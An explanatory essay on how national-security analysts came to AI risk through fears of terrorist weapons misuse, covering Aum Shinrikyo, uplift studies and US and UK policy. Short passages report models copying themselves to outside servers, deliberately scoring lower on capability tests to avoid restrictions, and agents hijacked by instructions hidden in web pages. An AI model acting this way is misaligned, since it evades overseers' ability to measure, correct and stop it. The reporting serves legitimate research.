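# Catastrophic misuse and weapons proliferation as the security community's way into AI risk

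## What do misuse, proliferation and loss of control mean, and who is the security community?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct or stop them. Some AI researchers have worried about both for years. Most national-security analysts came to the subject later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of them focused on misuse and set loss of control aside. They worried that AI might help terrorists, criminals or weak states make weapons of mass destruction, or cripple power grids, banks and hospitals.

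"The security community" is a loose name for the people whose job is to protect a state from attack, including officials in defence ministries and intelligence agencies, the diplomats and technical staff who try to stop dangerous weapons from spreading, and the think tanks that advise them. In Washington it includes parts of the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, along with outside organisations such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, and the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. Members of this community disagree about AI, but they share a vocabulary and a habit of analysis that long predate chatbots.

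### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The simplest way to tell the dangers apart is by whether anyone intended the harm. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to help grow a dangerous virus intends harm, so this is misuse. If automated trading systems react to each other's orders until a market crashes, the crash is an accident because nobody intended it. The US Department of Homeland Security's glossary of risk terms for its staff (DHS, 2010) defines an accidental hazard as a source of harm that arises from negligence, error or unintended failure.

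Loss of control differs from an ordinary accident in that the people in charge cannot end it. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) might copy itself to outside servers and keep working after its operators switch off the original. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study that showed a small part of this. Researchers presented code to a model as its own, and the model copied it to new servers when given the opportunity.

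These categories overlap. Someone could instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that such systems ought to be free, and misuse would then become loss of control. Attackers can also hijack another person's AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page. For this reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats intent as only one of several dimensions of a risk, and separately records whether a human, an AI system or both cause the harm.

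"Loss of control" is the least settled of these terms. One AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date". Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it more broadly, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that this definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, covering any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which could include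 a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails.

Security officials have an extra reason to be confused by the term "loss of control", because they already use it for other things. Stix and colleagues found that American defence documents use it to mean an enemy gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, and that the nuclear field uses it to mean a radioactive source has gone missing.

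### Catastrophic and existential risk

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer for national-security readers, ranks crises by how well states can cope with them. Local authorities handle an emergency, while a disaster requires a regional response. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and at first exceeds even that. The government cannot manage the effects, or mismanages them, resulting in large-scale death or economic damage. An existential event overwhelms every state's ability to respond and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

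The US Code, as published on govinfo, contains something close to this. It describes a catastrophic incident as one that may rapidly exceed the resources of state and local government and of private-sector authorities. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which excludes a collapse of civilisation with some survivors, though CNAS counts that as existential. Chin uses a rougher threshold for catastrophe, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of it. An attack that killed 100,000 people in one country might fall below that threshold, but it would still be a catastrophe when measured against state capacity, which is the more useful measure for people who work for states.

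Misuse and loss of control can each cause harm of varying severity, though people tend to associate misuse with catastrophe and loss of control with extinction. Stix and colleagues sort loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and too small to count as a national-level event in US homeland-security assessments. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control covers outcomes that are both permanent and as severe as possible, such as extinction. A bounded case would then be a catastrophe that a government might recover from, like a very bad terrorist attack. Misuse could in principle be as severe as strict loss of control, if someone released an engineered pathogen that no state could contain.

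### Weapons, models and their spread

Officials group unconventional weapons as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Much of the knowledge and equipment behind them is dual use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful applications. AI models are also dual use. Chin notes that a model with strong abilities in biology can assist medical research, but the same abilities can help a malicious actor develop a weapon.

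Since the knowledge is often available elsewhere, the important question is how much a model adds. Analysts call this uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other tools already available. An uplift study compares people who have the AI system with people who have some baseline, usually the internet. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices finish a laboratory task with web search alone, and 15 of 100 do so with web search and a chatbot. The uplift is five percentage points. Saying that the chatbot made success one and a half times as likely describes the same result but gives a rather different impression.

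Who has access to the model also matters. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot apply those controls to the downloaded copies or recall them. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would also be free of those controls.

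In this debate, proliferation can mean either the spread of weapons that AI makes easier to build or the spread of the AI models themselves.

Security officials had an established vocabulary for the spread of weapons. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, defines nonproliferation as measures to prevent the spread of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. People often run it together with neighbouring ideas that Daase and Kuhn, in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, keep apart:

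- Arms control usually means negotiated limits on the weapons that rival powers hold, with the aim that neither has a reason to strike first.
- Nonproliferation limits the number of holders, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does by committing states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.
- Counterproliferation pursues the same end through police, intelligence agencies and armed forces, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.
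- Disarmament eliminates the weapons.

Nonproliferation was developed with states in mind. In arguments about AI, the feared new holder is often a non-state actor that signs no treaties, such as a terrorist organisation, a criminal gang or a lone attacker. This is one reason the nuclear comparison is contentious.

### How security analysts score a danger

Homeland-security analysts usually break a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a deliberate attack, DHS treats threat as the likelihood that an adversary will attempt it, given the adversary's intent and capability. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. Consequence is the effect, commonly in lives, money, damage to an organisation's mission and psychological harm. The simplest version multiplies the three:

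risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

An example from DHS gives values for the first two terms. In it, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone attempts an attack, a 10 per cent chance that the guards fail to stop it, and a 30 per cent chance that the security equipment also fails. The chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0015. If such an attack would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is 1.5 lives.

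The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the division of risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but rejected multiplying the three to estimate the risk of terrorism. Multiplying treats the terms as independent, and terrorists make them depend on one another by looking for targets that are badly defended and where an attack would do the most harm. If one government building has barriers round it, they may choose the building next door. The division is still used, but more to organise thinking about risk than to calculate it.

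A terrorist with a chatbot fits the security community's existing definition of a threat. DHS distinguishes an adversary, who may have the intent to do harm without the capability, from a threat, which has both. A group that wants to release a nerve agent but doesn't know how to make one is an adversary but not yet a threat. If a chatbot supplies the missing knowledge, the group becomes a threat, and the analyst can leave the rest of the assessment unchanged. In these terms, uplift is an increase in an adversary's capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, similarly describes AI-assisted hacking as existing malicious intent paired with enhanced capability. Because the claim that chatbots provide uplift fits these definitions, an official could understand it quickly and know which colleagues to call, but experiments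 are needed to show whether chatbots do supply what such groups lack.

The scheme is awkward to apply to loss of control, where there is no terrorist. The Federation of American Scientists explains threat as "who acts and why", and here both are in doubt. DHS defines intent as a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective. Whether an AI system has such a state or desire is a philosophical dispute that intelligence agencies have no procedure for settling. Chin observes that even the phrase "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

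An analyst could classify loss of control as a hazard instead, like an earthquake or a leaking storage tank. DHS allows for this by making the threat term the likelihood that the hazard occurs. For natural hazards, analysts typically estimate that likelihood from past frequency. Severe loss of control has no past frequency, but analysts could estimate its likelihood from expert judgement, as they do for nuclear terrorism, which has no past frequency either.

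The 2010 DHS glossary separates adaptive risks, which come from people who change their behaviour in response to defences, from non-adaptive risks, such as floods. It has no category for an AI system that begins as an engineering failure but responds to the measures against it, as an AI system could. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions.

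Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. These correspond roughly to capability, intent and vulnerability, and the comparison doesn't require claiming that AI has a mind. Analysts can judge a terrorist's intent from intercepted messages, informants, manifestos and past attacks, but for a model's propensity they have mainly test results, which are less reliable when the model can recognise a test. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that published expert opinion was still divided. Some experts found human extinction plausible, while others thought AI would never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

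It is not surprising that the security community accepted misuse more readily than loss of control, since misuse fit its existing habits, but that fit is weak evidence that the danger is real. How did misuse gain acceptance among people who had little patience for talk of rogue machines, and how good is the evidence that AI helps attackers? Which ideas did they borrow from nuclear, chemical and biological nonproliferation, and do those ideas work for something that anyone with a copy can run? Did the attention to terrorists make it easier or harder to discuss AI systems escaping human control?

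## What did security analysts already fear about terrorists and mass-casualty weapons?

For almost three decades before ChatGPT, security analysts worried that a small group might kill on a scale that once required an army. Their standard case was a Japanese sect that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Analysts never agreed on whether the attack was a warning of worse to come. Some pointed out that the sect had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, and still killed nobody with its biological weapons.

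### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The sect Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. Afterwards, Asahara seems to have decided to bring about the apocalypse he had been predicting. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan. The subway attack of 20 March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

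Sarin, the nerve agent in that attack, was something of a second choice. Bleek explains in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that because the group's biological weapons kept failing, members pursued chemical weapons alongside them and finally instead of them. From 1990 they sprayed liquids they hoped would spread botulinum toxin or anthrax at targets including American naval bases, Narita airport and Japan's parliament. No one is known to have fallen ill, including the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Neighbours of one Aum building complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

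By Bleek's account, members working on the biological programme seem never to have obtained a dangerous strain. If they had, they would probably have struggled to grow it, would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and would have spread it badly. The man in charge had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria.

Much of this comes from interviews with Aum members, some on death row, for Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's CNAS report *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said when he presented the report that someone with the right training could make a chemical agent by following a recipe, while biology required "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

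Rosenau (2001) had already concluded in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that mass-casualty bioterrorism might be far more difficult than many people claimed. Bleek mostly agrees but warns against taking too much comfort from one very odd case. Aum's members were often bunglers, and a more careful group might get further. Aum also kept trying after each failure and eventually killed people with a different weapon.

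The second case came in the weeks after 11 September 2001, when someone posted dried anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people contracted anthrax and five died. The letters held only about 15 grams of spores in total, but one estimate in the WMD Commission's *World at Risk* (2008), a report to Congress and the president, puts the economic cost at more than $6 billion. Health officials weren't ready, and three times they told the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw that his assistants' sores were spider bites.

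In 2008 the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. Ivins had worked for decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and had killed himself shortly before prosecutors were due to indict him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the attacker was a government specialist with the skills and the laboratory that Aum lacked, so the case was evidence of what an insider could do and analysts could learn rather little from it about amateurs.

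### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Eighteen months before the letters, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) in *Wired* magazine. It stated the fear in its most general form. Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had usually required large-scale activity. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither large facilities nor rare materials. He warned that an individual with the right knowledge could do enormous damage, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made this worse, because an engineered organism can multiply, while a bomb explodes only once.

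Joy proposed that scientists give up some lines of research altogether. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. As he understood it, the government had realised that rogue states and terrorists could easily copy weapons that had taken great effort to invent. He admitted that verifying compliance would be hard for technologies that companies develop and sell, and that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely.

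Joy was just as worried about machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions had alarmed him, and he quoted at length a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about people who come to depend so heavily on intelligent machines that they can no longer switch them off. Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy's essay, one of the best-known technology essays of its time, covered both misuse and loss of control, but the counterterrorism policy of the following years dealt only with misuse.

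The 2001 attacks made officials more afraid of terrorists, and the exposure of a nuclear smuggling network in 2003 made them worry that such a network could supply them. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and his network collapsed after authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire these weapons, guard and account for the relevant materials, and control their export.

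The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds even countries that never joined the weapons treaties. But most of its practical measures concern things that guards can lock up or customs officers can stop at a border.

### The commission's forecast for 2013

Congress set up the WMD Commission to work out how to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led it, and its members and staff interviewed more than 250 officials and outside experts. In December 2008 the commission forecast that, without urgent action, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

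The commissioners' reasoning was more cautious than the forecast. They accepted that no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, and they thought Aum's failure was a good reason not to exaggerate the threat. Al Qaeda had the intent but not the capability, and its efforts had gone no better than Aum's. It hired a Pakistani veterinarian to set up a laboratory, but he quit over his pay. His successor, who had studied biology in California, fled after the American invasion of Afghanistan. Osama bin Laden's aides tried to buy uranium for $1.5 million and were swindled.

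The commissioners feared that a group could gain capability quickly by recruiting someone who already had it. They advised the government to worry less about terrorists becoming biologists than about biologists becoming terrorists. The later fear about chatbots reverses this priority, because if an AI system could stand in for the biologist, a group would no longer need to find, pay and trust one.

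The attack had not happened by the end of 2013. Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, found no terrorist incident with weapons of mass destruction anywhere in the world, leaving aside the FBI's very broad definition of the term. Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center, counted only white-powder hoaxes and a few abortive attempts with ricin, a plant poison. Western governments blamed the Syrian state for the worst chemical attack of that year, which used sarin at Ghouta, outside Damascus. International investigators later found that the terrorist group Islamic State had used sulphur mustard in Syria in 2015, but this too was a chemical weapon, and it did not cause mass casualties.

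The failed forecast is some evidence against the commissioners' judgement, but it falls well short of a refutation. Suppose they meant a 60 per cent chance of an attack within five years, and a sceptic would have said 10 per cent. The commissioners then gave a 40 per cent chance of no attack and the sceptic gave 90 per cent, so five years without an attack favour the sceptic by a little over two to one. Prevention may also have worked. Mauroni could not tell whether the campaign against al Qaeda had stopped such plans or whether terrorist groups had never been very interested or able.

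The forecast was also less dramatic than it sounded. Henry Sokolski, a commissioner who criticised it, told the Arms Control Association's magazine in *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that it depended on a government estimate in which the attack might be a single letter that killed one person or several. This makes the forecast's failure look worse, because even an attack that small would have fulfilled it. Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, said it was time to "retire the fear card".

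The commissioners restated their prediction in a report to President Obama (WMD Commission, 2010). In reply, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) accused them of exaggeration. It argued that planning exercises often assumed unrealistic properties for the disease and ignored the difficulty terrorists would have in organising an attack. Weapons specialists had already heard a similar warning when AI companies began to talk about bioterrorism within two or three years.

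### Is practical skill the real barrier?

The quarrel over the forecast came from a disagreement about what stops people from making biological weapons. One side thought the main obstacle was access to information, materials and equipment, all of which were getting cheaper. The other thought it was tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't fully get from written instructions.

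*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) traced much of the first view to the founders of synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer. Rob Carlson, one of its leading figures, called the spread of skills inevitable. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described the field as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". The genetic sequences of dangerous organisms were already online, and the price of made-to-order DNA was falling.

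*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* points out that synthetic biologists advertised lower skill requirements as a benefit, while security officials feared them. The danger was growing if the advertising was accurate and smaller if biology still took years of practice, but in that case the field had also achieved less.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University made the most detailed case for the other side in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which examines state programmes and Aum's. The Soviet Union employed more than 50,000 people on biological weapons and succeeded in producing them. But she stresses how little it got for the effort in her reply to reviewers in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016). By the 1960s, its results were similar to America's despite a twenty-year head start. In its last two decades, it failed to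 produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents, even with vastly expanded facilities.

Her explanation is that scientists pass on laboratory skills by working together over long periods, and the Soviet authorities kept breaking up teams, interfering in the science and enforcing secrecy. So even an unverified ban can hinder a weapons programme, because it pushes the work underground, where scientists find it harder to learn from one another. Some reviewers doubted that the Soviet programme had achieved so little, or thought that scientists' freedom from political control explained more than she allowed. She does not think biological weapons are impossible. When one reviewer asked why governments shouldn't let their enemies waste money on them, she answered that weapons that are unachievable in one setting may be possible in another.

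Kathleen Vogel of Cornell University argued that intelligence analysts had overlooked all this because they concentrated on written knowledge and finished technology. Patel (2013), in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, reports her example of Curveball, the informant who described mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq. Technical analysts found his account so convincing that they sought no further confirmation. Their non-technical colleagues, who worked separately, could have told them he was a taxi driver.

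"Tacit knowledge" covers several things, and Jefferson and colleagues distinguish three:

- Some of it could be written down, but nobody has bothered or wanted to.
- Some is bodily skill, which a person acquires through practice or from a teacher.
- Some belongs to a group and comes from specialists in different subjects working together.

A system that answers questions could plausibly supply much of the unwritten advice. It is harder to see how it would teach manual skills or replace a team, though it might help people find their mistakes faster. Jefferson and colleagues cite a student competition in synthetic biology as evidence that skill still matters. The teams had guidance from senior scientists, yet one student gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. Observers of two other teams saw repeated cycles of failed experiments. Undergraduates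 working to a deadline are an imperfect stand-in for a patient terrorist group, and they had poorer tools than those available now.

The dispute over avian influenza research made officials choose between the two views. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, altered the H5N1 virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals leave the methods out of the published papers. In 2012 it reversed itself and both papers appeared. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the board's first review missed important details, which came out only when the World Health Organization gathered scientists who worked with flu viruses. She wants such scientists on any panel that judges a new technology, along with social scientists who study how laboratories work.

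Neither side could settle the matter. The cases were few and old, and Lynn Eden, who introduced the 2016 roundtable, asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions would hold for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The public record may also be incomplete. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) quotes Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, who testified in 2023 that classified files contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" with non-state actors and biological weapons, a claim outsiders cannot check. Uplift trials with language models later tested part of the disagreement experimentally. George Mason University (2024) reports that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has meanwhile extended her argument to AI, maintaining that new tools demand new expertise.

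### Two early links to AI

Brundage, Avin and colleagues connected AI to this older worry in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The 26 authors came from universities, AI laboratories and policy groups, including OpenAI and CNAS. They argued that AI would make attacks cheaper by doing work that had required skilled people, so more actors could carry them out. This is much the same argument as the one about falling skill barriers, but the scenarios mainly involved hacking, drones and propaganda rather than weapons of mass destruction. They also suggested that AI researchers learn from fields with more experience of dual-use problems and consider whether to publish some of their work less openly.

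Four years later, an experiment with drug-discovery software linked AI to chemical weapons. The organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland had invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how others might misuse its technology, a question its scientists had never considered. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from King's College London, describes how they took software that normally penalised toxicity in its search for new medicines and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours the software produced 40,000 candidate molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The team published the result as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) and recommended a hotline for reporting misuse and tighter control over access to such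 models.

The experiment showed how easily people with the right software could turn a medical tool towards harm. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, emphasises that nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, so the experiment did not show that they were as poisonous as predicted. It was also not an uplift study, since the people who ran it were professionals using their own system.

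Later accounts left out some of this. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, told the audience of a national-security podcast that the model could design thousands of new biochemical weapons within hours. To turn a listed molecule into a weapon, someone must still manufacture, store and deliver it. Aum already had plenty of poisons to choose from, and another 40,000 candidates would have done little to solve its actual problems. A well-equipped state laboratory might find more use for them.

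Filippa Lentzos, one of the scientists behind the 2022 warning, also co-wrote the 2014 article that criticised exaggerated fears of synthetic biology. The two positions are compatible, because the earlier article did not deny that there was a threat. Most would-be attackers would not have known how to run the specialist software used in the experiment. But ChatGPT came out eight months after the paper, and anyone could question it in ordinary language.

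## How did AI-enabled weapons reach the government agenda, and what do official documents say?

In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, a US State Department office that deals with the spread of weapons put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* identifies the office as the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gave officials technical briefings, won the contract. According to public records, the contract was dated November and worth $250,000.

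Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, had been briefing officials since 2021. By their account, many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible. The nonproliferation bureau was better placed to act because its staff already had a mandate to work across agencies on emerging technologies, including CBRN risks, and this division of government work is partly why AI became a nonproliferation subject.

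In the same month, the department asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, to study how AI would affect arms control. The department requested both studies before chatbots became a public concern. The board's 68-page report came out in November 2023. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), the board thought AI could help detect hostile nuclear programmes but "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development".

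Gladstone finished its report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in February 2024. The report followed conversations with more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and research groups, and gave equal weight to weaponisation and loss of control. It called for a regulator with the power to license advanced AI, criminal liability for some failures, and an international agency to verify compliance. It also borrowed the term "breakout time" from nuclear analysts, who use it for how long a state would need to produce the material for a bomb. In the report, it means how long someone would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best existing one. TIME reported two more drastic proposals: a ban on training models above a certain amount of compute, and possible jail terms for publishing the weights of powerful models.

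The executive summary offers little evidence of its own for either danger. It cites four sources for its opening claim that AI is creating risks comparable to weapons of mass destruction: an earlier Gladstone report; a theoretical paper on why optimal decision-makers tend to seek power; a tweet about malware by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The first page carries a notice that the views are not the State Department's. The department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to its list.

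### A Senate hearing and a box of test tubes

Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. In two or three years, people might misuse AI for large-scale destruction, particularly with biology. Later still, humans might struggle to control more autonomous systems, which at the extreme could threaten humanity.

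He asked the senators to concentrate on the middle group, which he told them had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). He had signed a public statement that humanity should not neglect the later risks, but he thought they were too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle directly. His written testimony suggested approaching them through more imminent risks, such as misuse, "that serve as practice for them".

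Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and the study found that AI systems could supply some of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from recent progress and saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026. He kept the details for private briefings, so outsiders could not check either the finding or the extrapolation.

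Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector who chaired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, also briefed White House officials that year. He brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had provided the recipe.

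Accounts differ on who asked the chatbot. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) follows Casagrande's account, in which it gave him the recipe. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (Dance, New York Times) credits Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It reports that Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and gave them to a colleague, who took them to a White House meeting. Both accounts presumably describe the same box. If so, an expert asked the questions, recognised that the answers were right and prepared the samples, and nobody tried to assemble anything. The box showed that a chatbot would give out accurate information and that a professional could obtain the ingredients, but it could not show what a novice would have managed.

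Hersman and Nelson write that the briefing taught officials how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering such weapons. Casagrande (2023) was more careful in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, prepared for a Senate forum that December. His staff had asked leading models several dozen questions, each at least ten times, covering every stage from choosing a pathogen to releasing it. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and older versions did much worse. He added that this did not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a search engine or library would have served as well. No one had yet run an experiment large enough to settle that.

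He also said in his statement that Anthropic had approached Gryphon to test its models and that Gryphon had been doing this kind of work since February 2023. That fits the six-month study that Amodei described without naming his partners. Much of the information behind the warnings from Amodei, Casagrande and, later, Gladstone's report probably came from one set of tests, so anyone who encountered all three might have mistaken them for independent warnings.

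### Three dangers in the documents of 2023 and 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition had three examples of how a model might do so:

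- by substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks, through automatic discovery and exploitation of software flaws in a wide range of targets
- by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The word "or" joins the three, so a model that could deceive its operators would qualify even if it could not help anyone make a chemical weapon. The definition therefore gave loss of control the same standing as chemical weapons, but the rest of the order gave it less. CBRN weapons had their own section, as did critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, with deadlines for named departments. Loss of control had no section of its own, though the reporting rules covered it. They required companies training the largest models to tell the government about tests for self-replication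 as well as tests for help with biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

Two days after Biden signed it, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. The British government held separate round-table discussions on misuse and loss of control. The resulting Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China joined, referred to substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, at the summit.

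In April 2024 the US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for what they called extreme AI risks. It covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats but not loss of control. The senators proposed federal oversight of the most powerful chips and the largest models, whether general-purpose or built for fields such as bioengineering. They did not settle whether an existing department or a new agency should be the overseer. They and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill that December, too late for the outgoing Congress to take it up.

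The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued that October, assigned duties in the most detail. It gave the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body set up by the Biden administration after Bletchley, 180 days to test at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperated. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior," or automate the development of other models with these abilities.

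Agencies that could use secret information were to complement the institute's unclassified tests with classified ones. The National Security Agency was to build tests for cyberattack, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, was to build tests for nuclear and radiological weapons. The Energy Department was to start a pilot project on testing for chemical and biological weapons. The planners of those tests were told to make sure that nobody mistook the work for a weapons programme, an unusual instruction drawn from arms control. No agency had to build classified tests for autonomous behaviour. The institute also had to write guidance for companies on measuring dangerous capabilities. The listed topics were biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but not autonomy.

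The difference may exist because the nuclear agency has expert staff and secret knowledge about bombs, so it can add something to a company's own tests. No part of the government had comparable secret knowledge about machines that deceive their operators.

### New names in 2025

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence officials and ministers. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. These examples did not include loss of control over AI, and the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

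The institute continued its research on loss of control after the February announcement. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself and survive, such as renting computers and moving its own weights. In July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

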